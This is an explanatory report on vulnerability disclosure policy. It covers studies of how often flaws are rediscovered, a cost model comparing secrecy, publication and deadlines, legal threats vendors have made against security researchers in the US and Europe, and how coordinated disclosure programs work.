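RAND obtained the records of a group of exploit developers, which it gave the pseudonym BUSBY. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of them for flaws still unknown to the public. Other people publicly revealed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw, but a quarter lasted less than a year and a half.

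*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software projects' bug trackers to count the serious flaws that at least two independent parties had reported. These projects usually mark a report as a duplicate if someone else has already reported the same flaw.

| Software | Years | Flaws in sample | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
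| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Schneier had long argued for disclosure, but he and his co-authors published their data and corrected it when critics found mistakes. Some of the duplicates in the Chrome tracker existed because Google's own testing software, or one person, had reported the same flaw twice. After they removed these and rechecked Firefox, the rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points. The first edition of *Taking Stock* had also suggested that flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revised edition dropped the section on intelligence agencies.

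The two estimates differ for several reasons. Professional exploit developers look for flaws that will last, and may find them by reading code closely. Many people who report bugs use fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. RAND suggested that the two groups may be finding different flaws. The measurements also differ, because a bug tracker shows duplicates only until the patch comes out, after which there is little point in reporting the flaw again. OpenSSL's low figure may be partly due to its record-keeping. Two teams found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records name only one.

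Neither study measures how often a criminal finds a flaw and keeps quiet, which is what matters most to the invoice company's customers. RAND could detect a rediscovery only if it became public, and Herr and colleagues only if the finder reported it. The closest thing to a direct observation comes from exploits that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already used one in attacks. Herr and colleagues rightly advise against drawing strong conclusions from a sample of five.

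Rediscovery also tends to happen early. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicate reports arrived within a month of the original. This may be because people look at the same new code, or try the same new technique, at about the same time. If so, a flaw that has stayed secret for a year may be less likely to be rediscovered than one found last week.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

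People debating disclosure usually assume that somebody should be looking for flaws. Eric Rescorla questioned this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004). He tested the argument that Anderson credited to him, which depends on flaws being plentiful, by looking for evidence that the number left to find was shrinking. If it was, people should find fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years.

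Failing to detect a decline does not show that there is none, especially when data are limited. Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a longer and cleaner history. They traced each reported flaw in the OpenBSD operating system to the version that introduced it, across fifteen versions and seven and a half years. This let them separate old code from new, because newly added flaws can otherwise hide progress in removing existing ones.

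The OpenBSD study found strong statistical evidence that people reported flaws in the original code less often over time. But the improvement was slow, and half of the original flaws discovered had survived for at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, because its developers are unusually concerned with security and audit their own code. Ranum's impression, a year later, that the overall rate of new vulnerabilities was constant does not contradict this result, because the overall rate includes flaws in new programs and new code.

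If a program contained a million equally obscure flaws, as in Anderson's example, two people would almost never find the same one. A rediscovery rate of 10% or 20% suggests that the flaws people find come from a much smaller pool. RAND gave two possible explanations for its own low rate. Flaws may be plentiful, in which case disclosing one protects customers only a little, or they may be very hard to find, in which case few other people will find the same one.

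Some flaws seem to be much easier to find than others. If every Chrome flaw were equally likely to attract duplicate reports, a duplicate rate of 10.8% would imply that about 6% of the duplicated flaws had two or more duplicates, but about 20% did. So a program may have a small set of flaws that many people will find and a large set that hardly anyone will. Rescorla's argument could hold only for the hard-to-find flaws, and a finder can't easily tell which set a new flaw belongs to.

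### AI tools and rediscovery

Both rediscovery studies used data from before language models could find serious flaws. But Herr and colleagues counted it as a rediscovery when Google's automated fuzzing system and an outsider found the same flaw, reasoning that a widely available tool is also available to criminals. That reasoning applies more strongly to AI models, because two people who ask the same model to examine the same code are likely to get overlapping results, even if neither could have found the flaws without it.

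A model that can imitate expert analysis would undermine RAND's explanation of why so few outsiders found what its exploit developers had found. If the developers used slow expert analysis while everyone else ran fuzzers, such a model would help outsiders find more of the same flaws. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep, working from threat intelligence, had found a flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers had known about. This rediscovery helped the defenders, because Google could have the flaw fixed before the attackers used it.

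AI can therefore make it more dangerous to keep a flaw secret, but it can also shorten the period of secrecy, because a vendor that runs a good model on its own code may find the flaw before anyone reports it. Whether customers benefit depends on who searches first and how quickly the vendor can patch the flaw. The 6% and 13% figures are probably too low for 2026, but no study of comparable size has yet replaced them.

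### A worked comparison

To combine these measurements, suppose a consultant has found a flaw that no attacker knows about yet. Let r be the chance that an attacker finds it on any given day, c the daily harm from covert attacks after that, and D the number of days the vendor takes to fix the flaw if it is not made public.

If r is small, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within D days is about rD. The discovery will come halfway through the period on average, which leaves the attacker D/2 days to use it. The expected cost of silence is therefore about

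rD × c × D/2 = rcD²/2.

If the consultant publishes at once, open attacks begin immediately and do harm C per day until the vendor releases an emergency fix after f days. The cost is Cf. Publication is better than silence if

C/c < rD²/(2f).

Suppose the vendor would take two years to fix the flaw quietly (D = 730) but only ten days in an emergency (f = 10). The table also includes the case where the consultant reports privately with a 90-day deadline and the vendor meets it. The figure for this case is the same as for silence with D = 90.

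| Chance of hostile rediscovery per year | 6% | 12.7% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of two years' silence | 44c | 93c | 146c |
| Cost of publishing at once | 10C | 10C | 10C |
| Cost of a 90-day deadline that the vendor meets | 0.7c | 1.4c | 2.2c |
| Publishing at once beats silence if C/c is below | 4 | 9 | 15 |

The rates of 6% and 12.7% are close to those found by RAND and by Herr and colleagues, and 20% is a little below the result for Android. All are proxies, since they measure rediscovery by people who published or reported the flaw.

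The deadline does so well because the harm from waiting grows with the square of the time. Two years is about eight times as long as 90 days, so it leads to about 66 times as much harm. The deadline also does less harm than immediate publication whenever open attacks do at least as much daily harm as covert ones. Rediscoveries tend to come early, but allowing for this does not change the result much. If the whole 12.7% chance fell on the first day, the harm under the deadline would be about 11c, still less than under immediate publication unless C and c were almost equal.

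It is much less clear whether to publish or keep silent when those are the only choices, because the answer depends on C/c, which hardly anyone has measured. Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000, a range that includes every threshold in the table and extends far beyond them. Even a precise count of attacks would not be enough, because a covert attack on a government ministry might do more damage than thousands of attempts to infect home computers, many of which antivirus software will stop.

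D matters even more, because the formula squares it, and it is a guess about what a vendor would have done without pressure. The deadline is unnecessary for a vendor that always fixes privately reported flaws within 90 days, but Arora and colleagues' results suggest that many vendors would take longer. The emergency time f could be two days, as with Passport, or several weeks for a program with many versions to test.

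The example also assumes that no attacker knows of the flaw at the start. If one is already using it, silence causes 730c of harm, the deadline causes 90c and immediate publication still causes 10C. Publishing at once is better than waiting for the deadline if C is less than nine times c. The victims of the 18 zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras studied were in this situation, and a finder who sees signs of an attack has a much stronger reason to warn people immediately.

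AI would change the result mainly through r, the yearly chance of hostile rediscovery. If r rose to 50%, the shortcut formula would no longer be accurate, but the full calculation gives a threshold of about 33. Publication would then be better than two years' silence even if open attacks were 30 times as harmful as covert ones.

Finally, a vendor may miss the deadline. If the chance of rediscovery is 12.7% and open attacks are ten times as harmful as covert ones, immediate publication causes 100c of harm and silence causes 93c. Setting a deadline causes only 1.4c if the vendor meets it, but about 101c if the vendor misses it, because the consultant publishes on day 90 and the vendor still needs ten days for an emergency fix. With these numbers, setting a deadline is better than silence as long as vendors miss fewer than about nine deadlines in ten.

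## How have vendors used copyright and computer-crime law against researchers?

Researchers choosing between silence, publication and giving the vendor a deadline have to consider whether the vendor will take legal action. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, write that companies seldom go to the expense of suing a researcher. Some might still sue when they expect to lose, because a lawsuit can discourage other researchers.

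Many of the best-known cases come from the United States, where vendors can use several laws against researchers. Congress wrote the main ones to stop piracy and computer break-ins, but their wording also covers much ordinary security research.

### Section 1201 and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking mainly of music and films, but a computer program is a copyrighted work too. If the invoice company had encrypted its program to keep rivals from reading it, the consultant might break the law just by decrypting it to look for flaws.

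Copyright law's fair use doctrine very likely allows people to copy a program in order to test its security. But according to Park and Albert, most courts do not accept fair use as a defence to a section 1201 claim, so a researcher can be liable for breaking a digital lock even if everything they do afterwards is legal.

Section 1201 also forbids distributing tools designed mainly to bypass these measures, and a proof of concept might count as one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that defends researchers in court, advises that a report without code does not violate section 1201, although the research behind it might.

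The exact scope of the law is unsettled. Courts have applied it to the encryption on DVDs, anti-cheating software in games, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Vendors have argued that it also covers ordinary security features, such as the exchange of messages that logs a device in to a server. Several courts have held, however, that entering someone else's valid password is not circumvention.

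In 2019 Apple sued Corellium, whose software imitates an iPhone so that researchers can examine Apple's operating system. In December 2020 a judge found that Corellium's copying was fair use but left open the claim that it was selling circumvention tools, and the companies settled before any court decided that claim. According to EFF's undated guide, no court has ever approved a section 1201 claim against someone for reporting a vulnerability. The threat of such a claim has therefore depended largely on researchers' reluctance to be the test case.

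### The exception for security testing

Congress foresaw part of the problem and included an exception for security testing in section 1201(j). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* prints the text, which covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith. The exception has three limits that matter to researchers.

First, the tester needs permission from the computer's owner or operator, who need not be the vendor. A consultant who tests the invoice program on their own laptop arguably has permission already. Someone who wants to test a bank's website must ask the bank. The House of Representatives' report on the bill, quoted by Digital Law Online, compared this to testing a lock on another person's door, which requires that person's consent. Under this rule, Hobbs would have needed permission from the owner of the Westminster strong-room in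 1851, but not from Chubb.

Second, the testing must not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the exception names. A vendor with a good claim under another law can therefore also defeat the exception.

Third, a court must consider whether the tester used the results solely for the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer, and whether the tester handled them in a way that might help someone infringe copyright or breach security. Digital Law Online concludes that the exception does not excuse telling the public how to crack a system. That conclusion is stricter than the statute, which only lists factors for a court to weigh. Still, a researcher who planned to publish would be taking a risk by relying on the exception, and even coordinated disclosure normally ends in publication.

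A related exception for encryption research, section 1201(g), requires only a good-faith effort to get permission. But courts must consider whether the researcher is studying, employed or trained in the field, which puts a self-taught hobbyist at a disadvantage. Park and Albert report that few people have tried to use the permanent exceptions as a defence in court, and that none have succeeded. Temporary exemptions, which the government reconsiders every three years, now protect much more research.

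### Access "without authorization"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it illegal to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The government can prosecute violations, and private parties can sue if they have suffered at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts have counted what a company spends investigating an intrusion towards that sum.

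Researchers who test only their own devices generally don't violate the CFAA, but those who test someone else's computer may. If the invoice company stopped selling its program and offered the same features on its website, the consultant would need the company's permission to look for the same flaw. Swire's technical distinction between a program that customers install and a service that the vendor runs therefore also matters legally.

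It is often unclear whether an owner has authorized access. Courts have found people liable for accessing misconfigured servers that answered anyone who sent a command, even though engineers might call such servers public. Some courts have also treated a cease-and-desist letter, combined with terms of service, as evidence that later access was unauthorized. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, people who merely misuse access they legitimately have are generally not liable under the CFAA. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith research.

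US states have their own computer-crime laws. *Research Threats*, an archive kept by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, describes a case from Missouri. In October 2021 the state learned that an education website was leaking teachers' personal information. Josh Renaud, a journalist at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, had found the information in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. The newspaper held its story until the state had time to protect the data. Governor Mike Parson still called for a criminal investigation, and the county prosecutor took four months to drop the matter.

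### Contracts, trade secrets and defamation

Almost all commercial software comes with a license, and many licenses forbid reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). Park and Albert say that courts generally enforce these clauses, though the damages are usually small. A breach may also end the user's right to run the program, and anyone who keeps running it could then face a copyright claim as well. More often, the company just closes the researcher's account.

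Researchers at the firm modzero found a flaw in a product from Good Technology, which sold security software for phones. In 2013 a Good Technology employee told them that the company's license "pretty much disallows" reverse engineering and similar work to discover its "secret sauce". A bug bounty does not remove the risk of a lawsuit unless the company also promises not to sue.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. People may usually discover such a secret by reverse engineering, unless they have signed an agreement not to. EFF says it remains undecided whether a flaw can itself be a trade secret. The flaw has no value to the vendor, but the product may be worth more while customers don't know about it. In 2003 Blackboard obtained a temporary court order, based partly on this kind of claim, that stopped the students Billy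 Hoffman and Virgil Griffith from presenting flaws in its campus card system. The parties settled before the court heard full arguments from both sides.

Companies can also sue for defamation if a researcher makes a false statement that damages their reputation. Truth is a complete defence, but a loosely worded sentence can be hard to prove true. Park and Albert cite "they ignored the problem for years", which implies that the company knew about the problem and deliberately did nothing. In 2017 the password manager company Keeper sued the journalist Dan Goodin over an article about a flaw a Google researcher found in its product.

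Vendors have good reasons to keep some of these rights. A company watching its servers often can't tell a researcher from a thief, and a thief who gets caught may claim to have been doing research. *Research Threats* separately lists five cases that "crossed the line". In one, a student at Carleton University in Canada used a keylogger, a program that records what people type, to expose other students' information. A company that licenses its code on condition of confidentiality also has a legitimate complaint if the licensee breaks the agreement, even if the code has flaws.

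### The music industry's challenge, 2001

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group that wanted to prevent illegal copying, invited the public to break several technologies within three weeks. Most were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording for a player to detect. Winners could claim a prize if they signed over their rights and agreed not to reveal how the attack worked. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, assembled a team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. The team refused the prize money so it could publish.

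A workshop in Pittsburgh accepted the team's paper for presentation in April 2001. Felten sent a copy to Verance, which made one of the watermarks. Joseph Winograd, Verance's chief technology officer, objected that some specific numbers in the paper had no scientific value but would help people remove the watermark. He asked Felten to reconsider including them.

On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), wrote to Felten on SDMI's behalf. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, said that publication could lead directly to the illegal distribution of copyrighted music. Verance's watermark was already in commercial use on DVD-Audio discs, and a software patch could not change discs that customers already owned. But Oppenheim wanted to protect the owners of the music and the technology. Unlike the worms that worried Culp, a broken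 watermark did not harm the customers who had bought the product.

Oppenheim based his legal argument on the contest rules. SDMI had waived its right to sue people for attacking the sample recordings during the contest, but had kept its rights against anything the rules did not expressly allow. Publication was not expressly allowed, so he warned that the team could face action under the DMCA. He urged Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed.

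He sent copies of the letter to Princeton's general counsel and to the commanding officer of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the workshop's program chair worked. Tien, Scarselli and Barber (2001), in *Plaintiffs' Brief in Opposition to RIAA, SDMI And Verance's Motion To Dismiss*, give Felten's side of what followed. Lawyers for Princeton and Rice spent many hours on the matter, and Rice hired outside counsel. Xerox made it increasingly clear to its employee that it did not want the paper to go ahead. In a conference call, a lawyer for Verance said that even a description in an academic paper could be a forbidden "technology" under the DMCA.

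The team withdrew the paper. At the workshop, Felten instead read a statement promising to keep fighting for the right to publish (Felten 2001, *Reading Between the Lines*). He and his colleagues then asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they had this right. The RIAA responded that it would not sue over the paper after all, and the team presented its research at the USENIX security conference in August.

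The court dismissed Felten's case in November. Someone who attended the hearing wrote on Slashdot that the judge said a court may consider such a constitutional question only while there is a real and immediate threat, and that the RIAA had retracted its threat. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) says the team chose not to appeal because the government had stated in court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying access controls, and the RIAA had said much the same.

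Felten therefore published about four months late, without a ruling that would protect anyone else. The RIAA's retraction helped him, but it may also have helped vendors avoid an unfavorable ruling. Meanwhile, the FBI had arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he came to a conference in Nevada. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that bypassed the locks on Adobe's electronic books. A jury later acquitted the company.

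The brief by Tien and colleagues also lists effects on people who had not been threatened. The Pittsburgh workshop moved to Europe for its next meeting. A foreign engineer resigned from a conference committee over the DMCA, and another researcher decided not to submit a paper to an American workshop. The brief comes from a party to the lawsuit, so its claims deserve some caution, but it supports them with sworn declarations.

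### Cisco's routers, 2005

Michael Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), a security company in Atlanta. Cisco's routers directed much of the internet's traffic, and many engineers believed that an attacker could use a memory error in the routers' software to crash a router but not to take control of it. Lynn showed that an attacker could run programs on one. He prepared a talk on this for the Black Hat conference in July 2005, using a flaw that Cisco had patched in April.

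ISS approved the talk, then withdrew it after discussions with Cisco. Cisco sent people to tear Lynn's slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway, because he thought criminals were working on the same technique and customers needed to know how serious the threat was.

Cisco argued that the talk was premature and did not help protect the internet. The flaw had a patch, but Lynn's technique could work with other memory errors, and companies are slow to update routers because updates may interrupt their networks. Cisco also objected that Lynn had obtained his information by taking apart its software, which its license forbade.

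Cisco and ISS went to court within hours of the talk, relying on copyright and trade secret law. They settled with Lynn the next day, and he agreed to an order not to present the material again. The audience had already heard the talk, and if anything, the torn pages drew more attention to it. But Lynn had lost his job, and the settlement did not resolve whether reverse engineering a router to warn its users was illegal.

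### Boston's subway cards, 2008

Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the fare system of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA). The system's paper ticket, the CharlieTicket, stored the passenger's balance on a magnetic strip, so anyone who could rewrite the strip correctly could add money to the ticket. The plastic CharlieCard used a radio chip called the Mifare Classic, whose security other researchers had already broken.

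The students planned to present their work at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2008 and said they would leave out details needed to ride for free. The MBTA sued them two days before the talk. It accused them of violating the CFAA and said that publication would damage the fare system before the agency could investigate and repair the flaws. A judge ordered the students not to provide information that would help others attack the system, and they cancelled the talk.

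The conference organizers had already given the slides to attendees. As part of its effort to keep the flaws secret, the MBTA then filed with the court a confidential report in which the students had described the flaws to the agency. The report contained details that the slides left out, and anyone could read it through the court's public records system.

Ten days after the first order, a second judge refused to extend it, though the MBTA had wanted it to last another five months. He thought the CFAA's ban on sending a harmful program or information to a computer was unlikely to cover a talk to an audience. *Research Threats* records that the MBTA later hired the students as consultants.

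The MBTA's request for time was reasonable in itself. The students had met its staff only a few days before the conference, which left far too little time to replace cards or machines. The MBTA might have gained several months without suing if it and the students had agreed on a disclosure date.

### Two courts and one safety claim

A lawsuit in the Netherlands that same summer concerned the Mifare Classic chip. Its manufacturer, NXP, had sold it in huge numbers for public transport and for access to offices and government buildings. The chip encrypted its communication with card readers using a method that NXP kept secret. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the method and found it so weak that they could recover a card's key in seconds and copy the card.

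NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the researchers from publishing. It argued that criminals would use the paper to break into buildings and that customers would need years to replace their cards and readers. The university had warned the Dutch government and NXP months earlier.

The court ruled for the university in July 2008. It gave great weight to freedom of expression, including the public's interest in knowing about a serious flaw. It also held that NXP's losses came from selling a faulty chip, not from an article describing the fault. The researchers presented their paper that October.

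Five years later, Flavio Garcia, who co-wrote that paper, was at the University of Birmingham. He and two colleagues at Radboud had studied the Megamos Crypto chip, which many manufacturers, including Volkswagen, put in their car keys. The car starts only if the chip responds correctly to a coded challenge. They found how to recover the chip's secret key, which would let a thief start a car without the original car key. They told the chip's maker about nine months before they planned to publish in August 2013.

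Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to block publication, arguing that the paper would help criminals steal cars. It was willing to accept a version without the encryption method, but the researchers refused because they thought other scientists could not check their work without it. The judge acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. He granted a temporary order, and the researchers did not publish the paper until 2015, with one sentence removed.

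NXP and Volkswagen both said that publication would help criminals attack millions of devices that nobody could repair quickly. The Arnhem judge blamed the product for that danger, while the London judge thought the danger was a reason to block publication.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers learned the secret. The Radboud team worked out NXP's method by studying the chip and how it communicated. Garcia's team extracted the Megamos method from a program sold online for locksmiths and garages, and the judge thought it likely that the program's makers had obtained the method improperly. Volkswagen therefore had a stronger claim for breach of confidence than NXP did.

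But that is a reason to doubt the researchers' right to the information, not evidence that publication was dangerous. The program's availability weakens the safety claim, because any car thief could have bought it since 2009. The judge answered that extracting the method from the program took skill and that a published paper would make the job much easier. Levy and Culp had the same disagreement, and both courts had to settle it quickly, before a full trial and without measurements that might have helped them.

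Volkswagen's offer may be the best argument for the London ruling, because the public could have learned that the keys were insecure, and owners could have taken precautions, without a full account of the method. But the ruling also meant that for two years customers learned much less than they might have about a flaw that Volkswagen could not fix in existing cars with an ordinary software update.

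### Recent cases in Europe

A German court has convicted a programmer who reported a flaw in software from Modern Solution, a German company that connected shops' stock systems to online marketplaces. While examining the software for a customer in 2021, the programmer found that it connected to a database containing other firms' customer data. The program stored the password in plain text. A blogger helped him report the problem, but according to *Research Threats*, Modern Solution denied that the problem existed. The company then took the service offline, and the programmer published his findings.

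Police searched the programmer's home that September and took all his work equipment, including five laptops. He waited about a year and a half to get his computer and hard drives back. In June 2023 a court refused to hear the case because Modern Solution had not protected the password properly, but a higher court in Aachen ordered the lower court to hear it. In January 2024 the lower court convicted him of unauthorized access and spying on data and fined him 3,000 euros. The Aachen court upheld the conviction that November.

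German law protects data only if the owner has secured it against unauthorized access, so the case depended on whether a password that anyone could find in the program counted as security. Prosecutors alleged that the programmer had obtained the password by decompiling the software (turning it back into readable code). He said he had only opened the file in a text editor. The shops' customers had not given him permission to see their data, which makes the prosecution's case easier to understand. But without trying the password, he could hardly have known that it opened everybody's records, and the company's own notice about the incident called him an "ethical hacker".

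A disclosure deadline can also prompt a police report. In Malta in 2022, four computer science students emailed the makers of FreeHour, a timetable app, about flaws in it. They set a 90-day deadline for fixes and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. The company later said its lawyers had advised it to report the email to the police as a potential threat, partly because of the "90 day ultimatum" and the mention of money. Police searched the homes of three of the students. In its guide, EFF warns researchers never to ask for money in exchange for silence, but the students' email seems to have been a fairly ordinary attempt at coordinated disclosure.

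The Polish train manufacturer Newag has sued researchers who accused it of sabotage. Some Newag trains would not start after SPS, an independent workshop, serviced them. SPS hired the hacker group Dragon Sector to find out why. The group reported that the software contained hidden conditions that disabled the trains, such as a long time standing still or a location matching a competitor's workshop. It presented these findings in December 2023 at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany.

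Newag denied that it had put any such locks in its software. It called the accusations slander by a competitor and said that SPS was trying to avoid up to $500,000 in penalties for late repairs. It also told the rail regulator that unknown people had tampered with the control software of trains in service. This would be serious if they had changed anything that affects braking or signalling, and any railway operator would want to know who had altered the software and how they had tested it.

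In June 2024 Newag sued Dragon Sector for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in September it sued again for defamation and unfair competition. Both cases were still under way in May 2025. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, a Polish transparency group, classified them as SLAPPs, lawsuits intended to silence public criticism. Newag could win on copyright even if everything the researchers said was true, whereas it can win on defamation only if a court finds their accusation unjustified.

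### How much do legal threats deter research?

We can't tell from famous cases how often researchers abandon their work because of legal fears. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made this point when the US Copyright Office was considering an exemption for security research, objecting that supporters had produced very little evidence that section 1201 was stopping anyone.

For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues asked two academics and two independent researchers to request permission to test products from 75 companies. About half the emails mentioned section 1201. When a company did not reply, three of the four researchers followed up with a letter to its legal department.

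The analysis covered 53 of the companies. Fifteen gave permission, five refused, ten replied but never gave a clear answer, and 23 did not respond. Only two of the fifteen gave permission without conditions. Most wanted advance warning of any results, and four wanted control over what the researchers published.

Academic researchers obtained permission from 13 of 33 companies, compared with 2 of 20 for independent researchers. Some of this difference may be due to the companies, since 15 of the academics' 33 had a published policy on vulnerability reports, compared with 3 of the independents' 20. But the analysis left out 16 companies that never answered an independent researcher's email and did not receive a letter. Including them would make the difference larger.

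The experiment shows that asking permission, the obvious way to avoid a dispute, usually fails. A company that refuses or does not reply would not necessarily sue, since a busy employee may just not have wanted to promise anything in writing.

For the second part of the study, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about vulnerabilities to take a survey, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed enough of it to be included. About half had feared legal action over their work. Twenty-two percent had received a legal threat, and two had been defendants in court. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target.

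Only about 8% of those invited are in these results, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. To limit this bias, the researchers mentioned "challenges" but not the law in the invitation, and they mixed the question about legal concerns with four about ordinary obstacles such as lack of time or equipment. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with the legal question as with the others. The survey also probably missed people who gave up security research out of fear, since they were unlikely to be on a mailing list about it, and this would make legal concerns look less common than they are.

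Some of the written answers describe the outcome that was most harmful in the worked comparison. One researcher "sat on a vuln for a decade". Others removed files, destroyed their notes or gave their findings anonymously to a journalist. A legal threat that extends a 90-day wait to ten years may harm customers far more than the publication it prevented.

Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, as well as eight lawyers and other professionals who help researchers in trouble. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in a Lawfare article, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, that some of the researchers had abandoned projects and others had kept flaws secret.

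Researchers who keep a stock of unreported flaws become targets. One said a stranger had offered a large sum for the flaws and continued silence. The researcher refused, but admitted considering it. *Above the Parapets*, disclose.io's summary of the study, reports that three people had received such offers. The risk of such sales may be the strongest reason for vendors to be careful with threats, since Culp and his successors at Microsoft were as opposed as Schneier to flaws reaching unknown buyers.

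The researchers mentioned contract law as a risk much more often than anything else, followed in order by the CFAA, the DMCA and defamation. This suggests that reforming the CFAA and DMCA will leave a large part of the problem in place. Several lawyers described more encouraging experiences, and one said that vendors often withdrew a threat as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher.

Park and Thomas chose people who had experience of legal risk, so their interviews show what fear of the law can do but not how common it is. Pisaniello and colleagues say that the data are qualitative. Threats also don't always work. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a survey of 90 researchers and 22 journalists, found that 63% of those who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. The respondents had volunteered after seeing the survey advertised online, and people who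 had resisted threats may have been more willing to talk about it.

### What the archive of threats leaves out

disclose.io's *Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed incidents as of its 6 July 2026 update. The earliest dates from 2000, and the latest, from May 2026, concerns Microsoft. According to *disclose.io/threats*, many of the older entries come from a list that Brian Martin, the Jericho who answered Culp, started at attrition.org. *Research Threats* includes only cases that became public in some form, and researchers who have signed a settlement or a confidentiality agreement often cannot speak about theirs.

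The true number must be much higher than the archive's total. Twenty-two percent of the respondents to Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' small survey is 24 people, about a third of that total. The archive has no entry dated 2025, but someone may still have threatened a researcher that year. Changes in the number of entries may only reflect how much time volunteers had to add them.

The entries also range from arrests to a bank closing a researcher's credit card account. Missouri's dispute with the *Post-Dispatch* appears twice, and a few dates contradict the text beside them. Most entries tell the researcher's side and present the researcher as clearly in the right. The archive is useful for finding cases, but readers need the court papers to judge whether a threat was justified.

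The archive of threats can't be used to calculate how risky it is to report a flaw, because that would also require the number of reports that vendors received without making a threat, which is certainly enormous. The archive probably overrepresents threats that failed, since researchers who defy a company are more likely to talk about it than those who quietly delete the file. Its list of companies is still somewhat useful to a researcher deciding whom to approach, although a company may be missing because it treats researchers well or because its threats worked.

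## How does coordinated disclosure work, and why did vendors accept it?

While some companies sent lawyers' letters, others worked out a routine for coordinated disclosure with the people who found flaws in their software. This routine gives vendors the private notice that Culp asked for in 2001, but they no longer decide alone how long the finder stays silent.

### From report to advisory

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other agencies describe the process in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The invoice company could follow their advice like this.

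Before anyone has found a flaw, the company publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy that sets out what outsiders may test and where to send a report. It also puts a file called security.txt on its website, in a standard format that people and programs can read. The agencies advise against using the ordinary customer-support channel for reports, because staff there may overlook a report or reveal it by accident.

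In November the consultant sends the company a summary of the flaw, along with the invoice that demonstrates it by opening the calculator. Someone replies within two or three business days. Staff then triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. They should not assume that customers have followed the company's security advice, and they should give a dangerous flaw priority over new features.

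The programmers add the missing length check. They also look for the same mistake elsewhere, because a program that doesn't check the length of an invoice's title might not check the length of the customer's address either. If they send the patch to the consultant before releasing it, the consultant can confirm that it works.

The flaw also gets a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Without one, a customer might not realize that a vendor's warning and a scanning tool's alert concern the same flaw. Many vendors can issue these numbers for their own products. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC assigns the number in cases it coordinates if the vendor can't or won't.

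Finally, the company writes an advisory that lists the affected versions, the cause and severity of the flaw, any known attacks, and what customers should do. It also credits the consultant, if the consultant agrees. CISA and its partners want advisories on a page that anyone can read without logging in, and in a format that software can process. On the agreed day in January, the company releases the patch and the advisory together, and the consultant is free to publish a separate account.

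### When many vendors share a flaw

Suppose the flaw is in a free software library that the invoice program uses to read documents, and forty other products use the same library. If the invoice company publishes first, attackers learn how to break into the other forty. All the vendors therefore need to know about the flaw before any of them releases a patch.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact vendors and negotiate a common disclosure date. Before publication, CERT/CC generally shares information about the flaw with anyone it trusts who can help with the solution. This may include outside experts, its sponsors and vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. It may also warn operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk.

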